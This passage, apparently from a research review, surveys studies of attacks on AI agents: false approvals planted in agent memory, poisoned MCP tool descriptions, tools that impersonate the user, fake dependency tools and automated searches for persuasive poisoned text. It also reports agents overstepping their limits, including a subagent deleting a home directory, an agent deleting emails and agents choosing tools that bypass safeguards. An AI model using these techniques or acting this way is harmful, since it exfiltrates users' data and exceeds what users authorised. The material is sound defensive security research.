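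An agent can also produce a false record of consent by itself. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, use the term "endogenous authorization laundering" for cases in which an agent's own memory creates or retains a permission that the underlying history does not support. "Endogenous" means that the error arises inside the system. In their benchmark, EAL-Bench, one model writes memory from an organisation's records, and a second model acts on that memory without seeing the records. A ledger hidden from both models lists what the organisation actually authorised.

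In one example, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later narrows the permission to lunches. A record in the company's purchasing software then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The record can't change what the approver allowed, but the memory writer adds refreshments to the permission. When a request for $6,000 of refreshments arrives, the second model places the order, even though nobody has lied or tried to manipulate the agent.

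Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers and two as the acting model, in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. The errors depended heavily on how the writer updated its memory. When the writer kept structured records and was given the whole history at once, the acting model carried out between 0.3% and 1.5% of unauthorised requests. When the writer was given only its previous notes and the newest session, the rate was 10.5% in cybersecurity, 26.6% in procurement and 45.9% in finance. Real agents often have to work this way because long histories do not fit in the model's context.

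The researchers used the structured records to locate the error. Memory wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and when it did, the acting model went ahead in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the acting model carried out the unauthorised action in one of 390 trials. The model had followed the memory it was given, so a more obedient model would not have helped.

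In some errors, the writer failed to save a genuine change, such as a revocation. In others, it treated a statement by someone without authority as a new permission. In a separate procurement test, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when nobody restated an old permission, 17.5% after two restatements and 13.4% after four. A tool description that repeats the user's permission in broader terms would be a similar statement, although EAL-Bench does not include one.

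The agent's own activity log caused the same confusion. When the researchers fed the log back into the history, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own entries, compared with four in a control test with neutral entries. An agent that has done something once may therefore treat having done it as evidence that the action was permitted. But unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the share of legitimate requests that the agents completed fell by 14.3 points.

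Recording the source of each permission helped only in part. A filter that kept permissions only if every source they cited had the power to grant them reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. Some false permissions survived because they were stretched approvals, which cite the right person but misstate what that person allowed. Telling the writer to record only permissions from authorised approvers worked well in procurement and finance, but in cybersecurity it nearly doubled unauthorised actions, to 20.4%, because the writer more often failed to save genuine changes.

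The cases are synthetic, and the researchers refined them to be challenging, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary agents make these mistakes. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 news report of a related failure in practice. An email agent's owner had told it to confirm before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when the host condensed its context, and it deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

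Limits on permission can also disappear when agents divide up work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave agents 600 harmless office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for her own approval, such as sending a letter that the agent was to draft. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervision above the agents doing the work and 19.8% with three levels. The deeper arrangements also had more agents and hand-offs, so depth alone may not explain the increase. The researchers count a condition as weakened if an agent treats it as already satisfied. If an agent passes on "send it once I approve" as "send it", the next agent has no reason to check whether the user approved.

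Xu, Zhang and colleagues connect this problem to an incident in July 2026, when a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent running with full file-system access, which the user's request had not authorised. The account does not establish whether the subagent never received the one-directory limit or received it and ignored it.

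## Experiments that vary the wording of a claimed approval

A false note in memory can lead an agent to act as if the user had given permission, but the studies described so far don't show how much this depends on what the note says. Han tested this in *Weighing the Envelope* by planting a false approval in agents' memories, varying its wording, and pairing it with a warning about the same tool. This is the memory experiment most similar to a claimed approval in a tool description, although the claim was in the agent's memory rather than the description.

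### A false approval and a warning about the same tool

In Han's scenario, an attacker has already installed a malicious MCP tool and added a false entry to the agent's long-term memory, and takes no further part. The user asks for a routine check of the computer's status. The tool's description offers this check, but its code fetches the attacker's commands, runs them and sends back the contents of sensitive files (decoys in the experiment). The agent receives a made-up status summary, so the user sees a plausible answer.

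The false memory looked like an entry in a work log. According to the entry, the user had approved the tool, told the agent to call it without reviewing its code, and accepted responsibility for any problems. The entry also included a record of later successful uses. None of this had happened. The instruction and the record of success might sway a model, as might the claimed approval.

As a defence, Han added a label to the tool's description. It required the agent to find and read the tool's code before calling the tool, and forbade the call if the agent could not read the code. In one condition, Han also put a note before the memory stating that past records were unverified and could not be used as authorization or as a reason to skip a review.

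The test covered three hosts (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) and three Chinese models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3). Han ran each of the nine pairings 20 times under each of five conditions, for a total of 180 runs per condition. Han counted an agent as misled if it called the malicious tool, and an attack as fully successful if the attacker's server received the sensitive data. Han drew this distinction in an earlier paper, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), because a single attack success rate does not show whether the model refused or the host blocked the action. No host blocked anything in these 900 runs, so the two measures are nearly equal.

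| Condition | Attack misled the agent | Attacker received data |
|---|---|---|
| No label, no false memory | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Label only | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| False memory only | 100% | 100% |
| Label and false memory | 61.7% | 61.1% |
| Label, false memory and note | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Without a false claim of approval, the agents called the tool in 163 of 180 runs. With the claim, they called it in all 180. When the label was in place, the same claim raised the number of runs with a call from 17 to 111. Most of the claim's measurable effect therefore came from disabling a check that would otherwise have worked.

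The claim could still be strong when there is no label, because a rate already above 90% leaves little room for an effect to show. The 17 agents that did not call the tool may not have suspected it. In a separate test, Han swapped in a harmless tool with the same name and description, and agents without a label called it in 92.8% of runs. They evidently could not tell the two tools apart, and those that skipped the harmless one mostly used ordinary system commands to get the same information. The false memory may simply have led agents to use the tool instead of those commands.

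The note brought the rate down from 61.7% to 4.4%, or 8 misled runs, which is roughly the level with the label alone (17 runs), since the difference could be chance. Han did not test the note without the label, but agents with neither a label nor a false memory called the tool 90.6% of the time, so the note alone would probably have protected few of them. The note stops the agent from treating the memory as authority, so the agent goes back to following the label. Zhan and colleagues' label for what a memory could authorise had a similar effect.

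The averages don't show the large differences between models. Each figure in the next table is the share of 60 runs in which the attack misled the agent.

| Model | Label only | Label and false memory | Label, false memory and note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.3% | 78.3% | 13.3% |

GLM-5.3 mostly followed the label even when the false memory contradicted it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never called the malicious tool with the label alone, but called it in 54 of 60 runs when the false memory was added. A model's perfect obedience to a warning therefore does not predict how it will behave when it also reads a false approval, and a developer who tested only the label would have ranked these models wrongly. The host mattered less. With both the label and the false memory, the models called the malicious tool in 53.3% of runs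 on Claude Code, 58.3% on Hermes and 73.3% on OpenClaw.

Han repeated the five conditions with a second malicious tool, which offered to report network settings, and paired each host with a single model. Across 60 runs per condition, the attack misled the agent 100% of the time with no defence, 0% with the label, 100% with the false memory, 60% with both and 1.7% with the note added. With both the label and the false memory, the models ranked in the same order as with the first tool, at 95% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65% for MiniMax-M3 and 20% for GLM-5.3.

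### From a record of success to an order not to check

The false memory in the main experiment combined several messages, any of which could have caused the result. Han therefore wrote weaker versions and tested them on the Hermes host with two of the models, running each version 20 times per model. The label was present in every run.

| Memory | Both models (40 runs) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 |
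|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0% | 15.0% |
| Weak statement | 22.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Approval only | 35.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| No-review directive | 45.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Strong success memory | 85.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% |

The weak statement recorded only that the agent had done a similar check with a status tool before and that the user had found the result correct. The second version added that the user had approved the tool and accepted responsibility. The third added a standing instruction to call the tool directly in future. Han calls this third version a no-review directive, but in the English text of the paper's appendix, only the strong success memory used in the main experiment includes an instruction to skip reviewing the code.

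A claim of approval without any such order raised the number of misled runs from 3 to 14 out of 40, but a record of success alone raised it to 9. The claim of approval therefore added five runs, or 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. This test can't separate the effect of claiming that the user consented from the effect of reporting that everything went well last time.

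The largest increase, from 45.0% to 85.0%, came with the order to skip the code review that the label required. This fits the main experiment, where most of the claim's harm came from removing the check. An approval that does not mention the check seems to leave it partly effective.

Both models reached high rates, but in different ways. A memory saying only that earlier checks had gone well had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose rate then rose with each stronger version. MiniMax-M3 gave way in nearly half of the runs with that same memory. Han treats MiniMax-M3's dip from 50% to 40% as a sign that stronger wording does not always have a stronger effect, but the dip amounts to two runs. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) calculated for an earlier experiment that 20 runs per condition can reliably detect only differences of at least about 43 percentage points. The overall rise from no memory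 to the strongest memory is that large for both models, but the only single step that large is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's last one.

A further test suggests why the strongest false memory worked so well on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This test used no false memory, and the user insisted if the agent refused to run the status check. In one version, she replied that she knew the tool's risk and wanted to continue. In another, she addressed the agent's reason for refusing, for example by saying that she had reviewed the tool herself. The attack misled the agent in 3.3% of 60 runs with the first kind of reply and 8.3% with the second. With the strongest false memory, the attack had misled the same model in 90.0% of runs on the same three hosts and with the same label.

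This result is unexpected, since the user, unlike a memory entry, can grant permission. The likely explanation is timing. By the time the user insisted, the agent had probably read the code and seen what it did, whereas the false memory led the agent not to read it.

### Why the label worked and what it cost

To find out which part of the label mattered, Han compared three texts on the Claude Code host, with 60 runs per text across the three models. The rate was 10.0% with the full label and 86.7% with a shorter label, which described the tool's origin as unaudited and asked the agent to review the tool's behaviour but did not mention its code. The logs showed that agents with the shorter label checked only the tool's description, which the attacker had written.

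The third text matched the full label in length and format but did not require a review, and the rate was 96.7%. It also described the tool as fully registered, which might reassure a model, so the comparison was not quite neutral. But agents on this host had called the tool in every run without a label, so the reassurance could hardly have raised the rate. The full label's position mattered less than its content. The rate was 13.3% with the label in the system prompt, 10.0% with it in the tool's description and 1.7% with it in the user's message, and Han doesn't treat these differences as conclusive.

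The label also cut calls to the harmless status tool from 92.8% to 51.7%. Agents still completed 96.7% of the tasks, because those that avoided the tool mostly ran system commands instead. Reading the code did help agents tell the tools apart, since with the label they called the harmless tool far more often than the malicious one. MiniMax-M3 distinguished them best, calling the harmless tool in 91.7% of runs and the malicious one in 18.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the harmless tool in only 20.0% of runs, so its perfect score against the malicious tool came partly from avoiding the tool whatever it contained.

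When Han installed a harmless and a malicious tool side by side, agents without the label usually called both. In 180 runs with the label, agents called the malicious tool in 2.2%, the harmless one in 38.3%, and neither in 61.7%.

The label was least effective when the malicious tool was the only way to complete the task. It cut the share of runs in which data reached the attacker from 100% to 1.7%, but in 76.1% of runs sensitive information still ended up in the conversation, the agent's reply or a file on the computer. In 81 of those 137 runs, the agent had not called the tool. Some agents came across the secrets while reading the code or searching the system. Agents completed 34.4% of these tasks.

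This kind of label also works only if the agent can read the tool's code. If the tool runs on the supplier's own computers, as many MCP tools do, the agent sees only the description and the results. It must then either refuse every such tool or ignore the label.

### From memory to tool descriptions

Han put the claimed approval only in memory, so these percentages don't estimate its effect in a tool description. A model may trust a memory entry more than a supplier's text because the entry reads like the agent's own experience. But a description reaches the model whenever the host loads the tool, while an agent may never retrieve a particular memory. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

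The study has other limits. None of its three models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the test of graded wording used only two models on one host. Han did not correct for the large number of comparisons or test attackers who adapt to the label or disguise their code. A model judged the outcome of each run twice, and people settled disagreements. In the earlier study, the two judgments agreed in 92.4% of 1,200 runs. Errors in these judgments should matter less for the main results, because the data either reached the attacker's server or did not, and the two measures differ by only a few points. *Weighing the Envelope* is also a single-author preprint, and Han ran the repetition with a second tool.

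The earlier study supports the broad pattern through another channel, in which the attacker's agent sent a request directly to the target agent. The target's host could label such messages as untrusted. A strong label reduced the share of runs in which the attack misled the agent from 84.0% to 28.0% on OpenClaw and from 74.0% to 13.0% on Claude Code, averaged over five models. The attacker could also add a single line claiming that the message came directly from the local user. This false claim about who is speaking is closely related to a false claim about what the user approved. Adding the line roughly halved the strong label's advantage over a weaker one on the odds scale, though the effect differed between hosts.

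Han also gave agents memories of earlier tasks of the same type that had succeeded or failed. A memory of success made the agents easier to mislead and a memory of failure made them harder to mislead. Both effects were larger than that of any label. When an agent had one memory of each kind, the rate at which it was misled mostly returned to its level without any memory. These tests used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results strengthen the suspicion that some of the apparent deference to the user's approval in the later study is confidence in something that worked before.

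Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that unsupported statements of authorization also make models that review proposed actions more permissive.

A model can also produce the false approval itself. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes tests of a small MCP server with a tool that deletes notes. In one version, the tool deleted a note only if the call included a confirmation flag, an input that marks the action as confirmed. The flag was named in the tool's input schema and in the message the server returned when the flag was missing. With the coding agent OpenCode and four software kits for building agents, the model set the flag itself. A supplier who treats that flag as the user's consent is therefore relying on the agent's claim that the user approved. In another version, the server asked the user for confirmation through elicitation, and one of the kits, fast-agent, displayed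 the form and did not delete the note.

### Agents that overreach without any claim of consent

Agents use more access than they need even when nobody has claimed that the user agreed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and education. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and the other three have broader access, make longer-lasting changes or bypass safeguards. In one task, the user asks the agent to enrol a student in a course. The ordinary tools use the usual enrolment process, but one of the stronger tools forces the entry and skips the checks.

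The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a brief service outage, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools always work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count its choice as over-privileged if it uses a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones. They removed tasks whose wording made the stronger tools look preferable, and the tasks don't include a claim that the user has approved those tools.

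Six of the eleven models overreached in more than 30% of tasks. Most of the overreach followed an error. GPT-5.2, for example, chose a stronger tool at the outset in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 tasks on eight models. They also counted every use of a stronger tool, including uses after all three ordinary tools had failed once. These later uses were also unnecessary, because any ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The table shows the seven models that appear in both studies.

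| Model | Over-privileged choice, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged choice, Parkinson and colleagues | Any use of a stronger tool, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
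| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

The two studies' results are reasonably close except for Llama-3.1-8B, which often responded to errors in the rerun by calling a tool that did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low rates partly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

Parkinson and colleagues also tested their three smaller models without the initial tool errors. Qwen3-8B then used a stronger tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with 70.4% when the ordinary tools failed at first. An agent that meets an obstacle may therefore seek more access even when nobody claims that the user has approved it. A supplier's claim of approval would only remove a reason to hesitate, and it would be unnecessary if the agent doesn't consider whether the user agreed.

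This behaviour overlaps with capability escalation but differs from it. In ToolPrivBench, the user asked for the result and the agent was free to use all six tools, so using a stronger tool might cause needless risk without exceeding her permission. Forcing an enrolment past the school's checks is a clearer case of exceeding permission than correcting one record with an administrator's tool.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce how often it chose a more powerful tool than it needed. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B improved on both measures, though its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training aimed specifically at using the least powerful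 sufficient tool had a larger effect, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Parkinson and colleagues changed the tool descriptions, which makes their study useful for judging claims of approval. They added a note to each description stating the tool's level of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The notes reduced over-privileged choices on every model with much room to improve, by up to 19.3 percentage points on Qwen3.5-397B. On most models, though, the agents mainly tried more of the ordinary tools first and then used a stronger one anyway. In a smaller test on two models, most of the reduction remained after the researchers replaced 30% of the numbers with random ones. Text in a description can therefore change which tool an agent picks even when some of it is wrong.

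As a control, the researchers replaced the privilege notes with notes of the same length and format about each tool's response time. These had no bearing on access, but they raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of over-privileged choices from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because the model called a tool in more cases. A test of whether a supplier's false claim of consent in a tool description makes an agent overreach more often would need a similar control, to check that an irrelevant sentence in the same place does not have the same effect.

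## What benchmarks of poisoned tool descriptions measure

Han's false approvals were in the agent's memory, while several benchmarks put the attacker's text in the tool description, where a supplier would write a claim of consent. But these benchmarks mostly test whether agents follow an order that comes with a pretext, so they are better evidence of how far agents trust descriptions than of how agents respond to claims of consent.

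### Forty-five attacks on twelve frameworks

Shaikh and Montaruli, whose paper is due at a security workshop in November 2026, ran their tests in July. They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 agent setups, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The setups were 11 agent frameworks and, as a baseline, OpenAI's API with no framework.

Each agent had access to an honest server, with five tools for handling files and web requests, and to a malicious one. The agent's workspace contained a planted secret. The user asked for something harmless, while text from the malicious server was written to make the agent send the secret to the attacker's address. A separate program logged whatever arrived there.

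An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a call that served the attacker or if the log showed a request. Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, the attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 cases (22.9%). The evidence for these successes falls into three tiers.

| Strongest evidence of success | Cases | Share of successes | Share of all scored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issued the call | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
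| The attacker's address received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The attacker's address received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The 2.8% underestimates the harm because the set-up made many thefts impossible to confirm. In 1,067 of the cases in the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but sent nothing to the logged address. A real attacker running that server would already have whatever the call contained. In another 290 cases, the agent only read a planted file, which is a much weaker result.

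Nine of the twelve frameworks, including the bare OpenAI interface at 25.3%, had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code and found that no framework checks the content of descriptions, so it is not surprising that most performed about as well as no framework. The differences were larger for individual models. Between the best and worst of the nine, the rate differed by about 10 percentage points for a typical model and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

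The other three frameworks differed for reasons unrelated to security. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not allow two tools to have the same name, which stopped the 14 scenarios that copied the name of a legitimate tool. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed its models' outgoing calls. smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as Python code, which may make an attacker's text harder to recognise.

The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, at 0.4%, and Amazon Nova Pro the highest, at 49.7%.

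Finished applications seem to differ more than frameworks do in how well they resist prompt injection. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compares seven applications and reports strong guardrails in Claude Desktop but high susceptibility in Cursor. Finished applications can warn users, show them a call's inputs or restrict what a command can access. A developer who builds on a framework has to add most of these protections.

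### How vendors answered

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the host's review of tool calls protects against a description that changes after approval. LangChain received two of the reports. It replied to the first that its library should pass on a server's information exactly as supplied and is not the place to validate it. The second concerned tool inputs that escaped a format check, which LangChain considered intended behaviour.

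Microsoft replied about AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 version in the tests. It argued that the attacker must already control the server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. The company deepset gave a similar answer about its framework Haystack, but agreed to make the implications clearer in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody in the chain accepts responsibility. For claims of consent, however, LangChain has a point, because a library can't determine from a description alone whether the user agreed to share her contacts. Even the researchers' own scanner caught fewer than half of their scenarios. The MCP maintainers place the check with the host, which is better because the host may have a record of what the user decided, but this helps only if the host reviews the call. Microsoft's and deepset's reliance on trusted servers doesn't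 solve the problem, because even a trustworthy supplier cannot give permission for the user.

### Authority, annotations and pretexts

Shaikh and Montaruli also report success rates by class of attack: 27.2% for poisoned descriptions in general, 24.3% for false tool annotations and 3.3% for authority spoofing. A claim of approval is a kind of false authority, so the low rate for authority spoofing might suggest that such claims rarely succeed.

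The evidence for this is limited, though. A single scenario produces at most 216 cases, and the paper reports 210 for authority spoofing and 206 for annotations, so each rate apparently comes from one scenario. The authority scenario seems to have started as an attempt to get the agent to accept an older version of the protocol. If so, it relied on the protocol's authority rather than the user's. Shaikh and Montaruli do not explain in the paper what the false annotation claimed. A label that wrongly marked a tool as read-only would be most relevant, because a host might then skip its permission prompt.

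Elsewhere in the same study, false authority succeeded much more often, in 66.0% of cases, when a description in Chinese or German presented the theft as a mandatory compliance step and added marks of authority. The language and the pretext changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But the success rates of 3.3% and 66.0% are so far apart that the name of an attack class is a poor guide to how well a new claim of authority would work.

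In four other scenarios, the attacker's text included a false statement about how it had reached the agent, for example through a notification. The agent had no other evidence of the text's origin. Attack success rates ranged from 3.8% to 22.5%. Like a false claim of approval, these statements misrepresent where an instruction or permission came from.

The attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli describe use compliance and logging as pretexts, and none includes a claim that the user had already consented. The paper details only some of the 45 scenarios, and the full wording is in the released software. Therefore, neither the 22.9% nor any of the class rates is an estimate for false claims of consent.

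### MCPTox and the difference between intended and executed calls

MCPTox, the 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tested 16 mostly older models using 353 tools from 45 real servers. Four of the models were tested both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

The paper gives two sizes for the test set. The abstract and text give 1,348 cases, but the table of attack types lists 224, 548 and 725, which add up to 1,497. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could reflect an earlier version of the set or cases they later removed.

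In each case, the researchers placed a poisoned description in the model's instructions beside the descriptions of the server's real tools. They then gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool calls it wrote. An attack counted as successful if one of those calls used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether the calls ran or caused harm.

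The most successful attacks changed only the inputs of a call that the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. They worked in 46.7% of cases on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two kinds of attack that made the agent call a different tool. Stretching an approval beyond what the user agreed to could produce the same kind of error, because the action still looks like the one the user wanted.

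Agents rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent usually ignored it, but in 18.9% of failures the agent called the poisoned tool directly. Wang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because it is easier to notice, although calling an attacker's tool could also do harm.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *MCP SECURITY BENCH (MSB)* by running the tools. Their benchmark has 2,000 attack cases, and they judged most of the harm by inspecting the agent's workspace afterwards, for instance to see whether a sensitive file had changed. This method does not fit Shaikh and Montaruli's claim that earlier benchmarks measured only whether a model produced the harmful call.

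| Study | What counts as success | Average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model writes a harmful call | 36.5% | 72.8% (o1-mini) |
| Zhang and colleagues | The attacker's goal appears in the workspace | 40.4% | 60.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent issues a harmful call, or the attacker's address receives a request | 22.9% | 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |

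A call that a model writes may never run. The user may refuse it, its inputs may be invalid, or the framework may fail to carry it out. In AG2, models still wrote the harmful calls, but few of them ran, so AG2's rate was only 4.6%. A count of intended calls would have included these calls, and another framework might have carried them out.

A study of claimed approval should report both intended and executed calls, much as Han did. Intended calls are better evidence of whether a false statement persuaded the model, and executed calls give a better estimate of what would happen to a user, provided the test can detect the harm.

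The averages in the table cannot show which attacks are stronger or whether agents have improved, because the studies used different models, wording and counts. For example, attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, where the rate was identical across all nine of the similar frameworks. One possible explanation is that the model hardly used its tools there. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often agents completed the same tasks without an attack, so a model that couldn't use the tools would look like one that resisted the attack.

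### Tools that impersonate the user

In one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, a tool returns a result written as if it came from the user, with a message that the earlier task is finished and an urgent new task for the agent. This closely resembles a false claim of user approval, as does the false line about the speaker in Han's earlier study.

The impersonation succeeded in 45.7% of cases on average across ten models. A similar attack, in which the result was a fake error message with an instruction attached, succeeded in 39.2%. Posing as the user may have made the attack more effective, but the difference is modest and the two texts also differ in other ways.

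The results for individual models vary enormously. The next table compares impersonation in a tool's result with a plain order in a tool's description.

| Model | Order in the description | Impersonation in the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 20.2% | 45.7% |

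GPT-5 was almost never fooled by fake user messages in tool results, but it followed instructions in tool descriptions in nearly half of cases. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. So a model that resists fake user messages in tool results may still accept a claim about the user in a tool description. GPT-5 may have been trained to distrust tool results but to treat descriptions as part of the developer's setup. The benchmark doesn't test that explanation, and none of its cases include a description that makes claims on the user's behalf.

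Agents also gave away information when nobody impersonated the user. In the most successful of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, a tool had an extra input that it did not need, such as the name of the language model. Agents supplied this information in 76.5% of cases on average, and GPT-5 did so in 98.8%. A model's name is much less private than an address book, so the rate may not carry over to the calendar example. But the result suggests that an extra input may be enough by itself to get agents to disclose information. If so, a false claim of consent would only need to overcome any reluctance to share sensitive data.

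### Tools that claim other tools need them

Suppliers can also lie about how their tools relate to others. In *Les Dissonances* (Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2026), Li, Cui and colleagues studied tools described as needed by another tool. In one example, an existing financial news tool requires a company's stock symbol instead of its name. The researchers added a tool described as converting names into symbols, and the agent called it before the news tool, even though the model already knew the symbols. A tool in that position can record what the user is looking for or change the next tool's input.

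Li and colleagues built a program that generates such tools automatically and tested it against 66 real tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections. For at least 75% of them, the program could insert a malicious tool into the agent's work. Within that group, it could collect data for 72% of the tools and corrupt information for 68%, each roughly half of all the tools tested. These figures count tools that an attacker could exploit, so they are not comparable with the share of attempts that succeed.

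The descriptions in these examples offer a plausible service, which the malicious tool may even perform, and contain no order to steal anything. The agent's mistake is to believe that it needs the tool. These examples are better evidence about claimed approval than openly malicious orders would be, because false claims of necessity and false claims of consent both work by giving the agent a wrong reason to act. But a model may believe a supplier about what its tool is for, which the supplier ought to know, and still doubt the supplier's claim about what the user decided.

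### Real resistance or familiar attacks

In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, attacks rarely succeeded against the newest Anthropic models. The success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1.9% for Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 cases and cited the poisoned description, whereas outright refusals were rare in MCPTox.

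The low rate in newer models may partly reflect exposure to similar attacks during training, as the researchers acknowledge, rather than a better ability to recognise when a supplier's text should not direct them. The researchers took their scenarios from published techniques, some of which had been public for over a year. A model that learned the usual wording could pass these tests and still accept a new kind of false statement.

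Mistral Large 3 was vulnerable in 43.7% of cases, twice the rate of its predecessor, although newer models have generally had more opportunity to encounter published attacks. Exposure to those attacks therefore cannot explain the pattern alone, and developers probably have to train models against them deliberately. It is unclear whether such training teaches a general rule about suppliers or a set of recognisable examples.

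MCPTox offers limited evidence that the wording of an instruction matters. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with two well-known phrases that attackers use to give an instruction more force. On average, these raised attack success by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the first phrase reduced the success rate of attacks that altered a call's inputs from 47.7% to 6.4%, while the second raised it to 53.7%. The underlying instruction was the same, so the wording strongly affected at least this model.

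Resistance can also be narrow. In He and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 resisted MCPTox-style instructions at tool level but not when they reached a subagent as a user message. The low rates probably reflect a real improvement in resisting explicit orders in tool descriptions. They are weak evidence of how models handle a statement that the user has agreed, which contains no order and looks little like the published attacks.

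Models also do not always refuse when they recognize an attack. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, it identified the text as an attack but still made the harmful call.

Researchers could separate the two readings by writing new attacks with the same goals but unpublished wording, and comparing the results with those for the known versions. If a model followed the new attacks much more often, familiarity with the published wording would be the better explanation. It would be useful to include claims of consent in the test.

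### What fixed wording leaves out

A fixed test set gives every model the same attacks, which makes comparisons fair. Its results can also be stable. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran all their tests a second time, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points and 93.5% of individual verdicts stayed the same. But rerunning the same attacks does not show what happens when an attacker changes the wording.

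An average over many wordings can also hide one that often succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 44 of 45 descriptions never deceive a model and the other deceives it half the time. The average success rate is about 1.1%, but an attacker who finds that description will use it every time and succeed in 50% of attempts. Anyone who can run the model can search for it in private before publishing a tool.

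Some researchers have automated this search. *MCP-ITP* (2026) describes a system that generates poisoned descriptions for attacks in which the poisoned tool never runs. Shaikh and Montaruli report that the system had a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection. They also cite AdapTools, an attack that adapts its text and choice of tools and that succeeded 2.13 times as often as fixed attacks.

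Li and colleagues used a similar search to make agents prefer one tool over a competitor. Their program measured how often a model chose each description, had a second model rewrite the most popular ones, and repeated the process. In most pairings of tool and model, agents then chose the tool with the rewritten description more than half the time, though the rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Llama 3.1 tended to choose whichever tool came first, which produced many of its results near 50%. Choosing a tool is not harmful in itself, but an attacker could use the same method to search for the most persuasive claim of consent.

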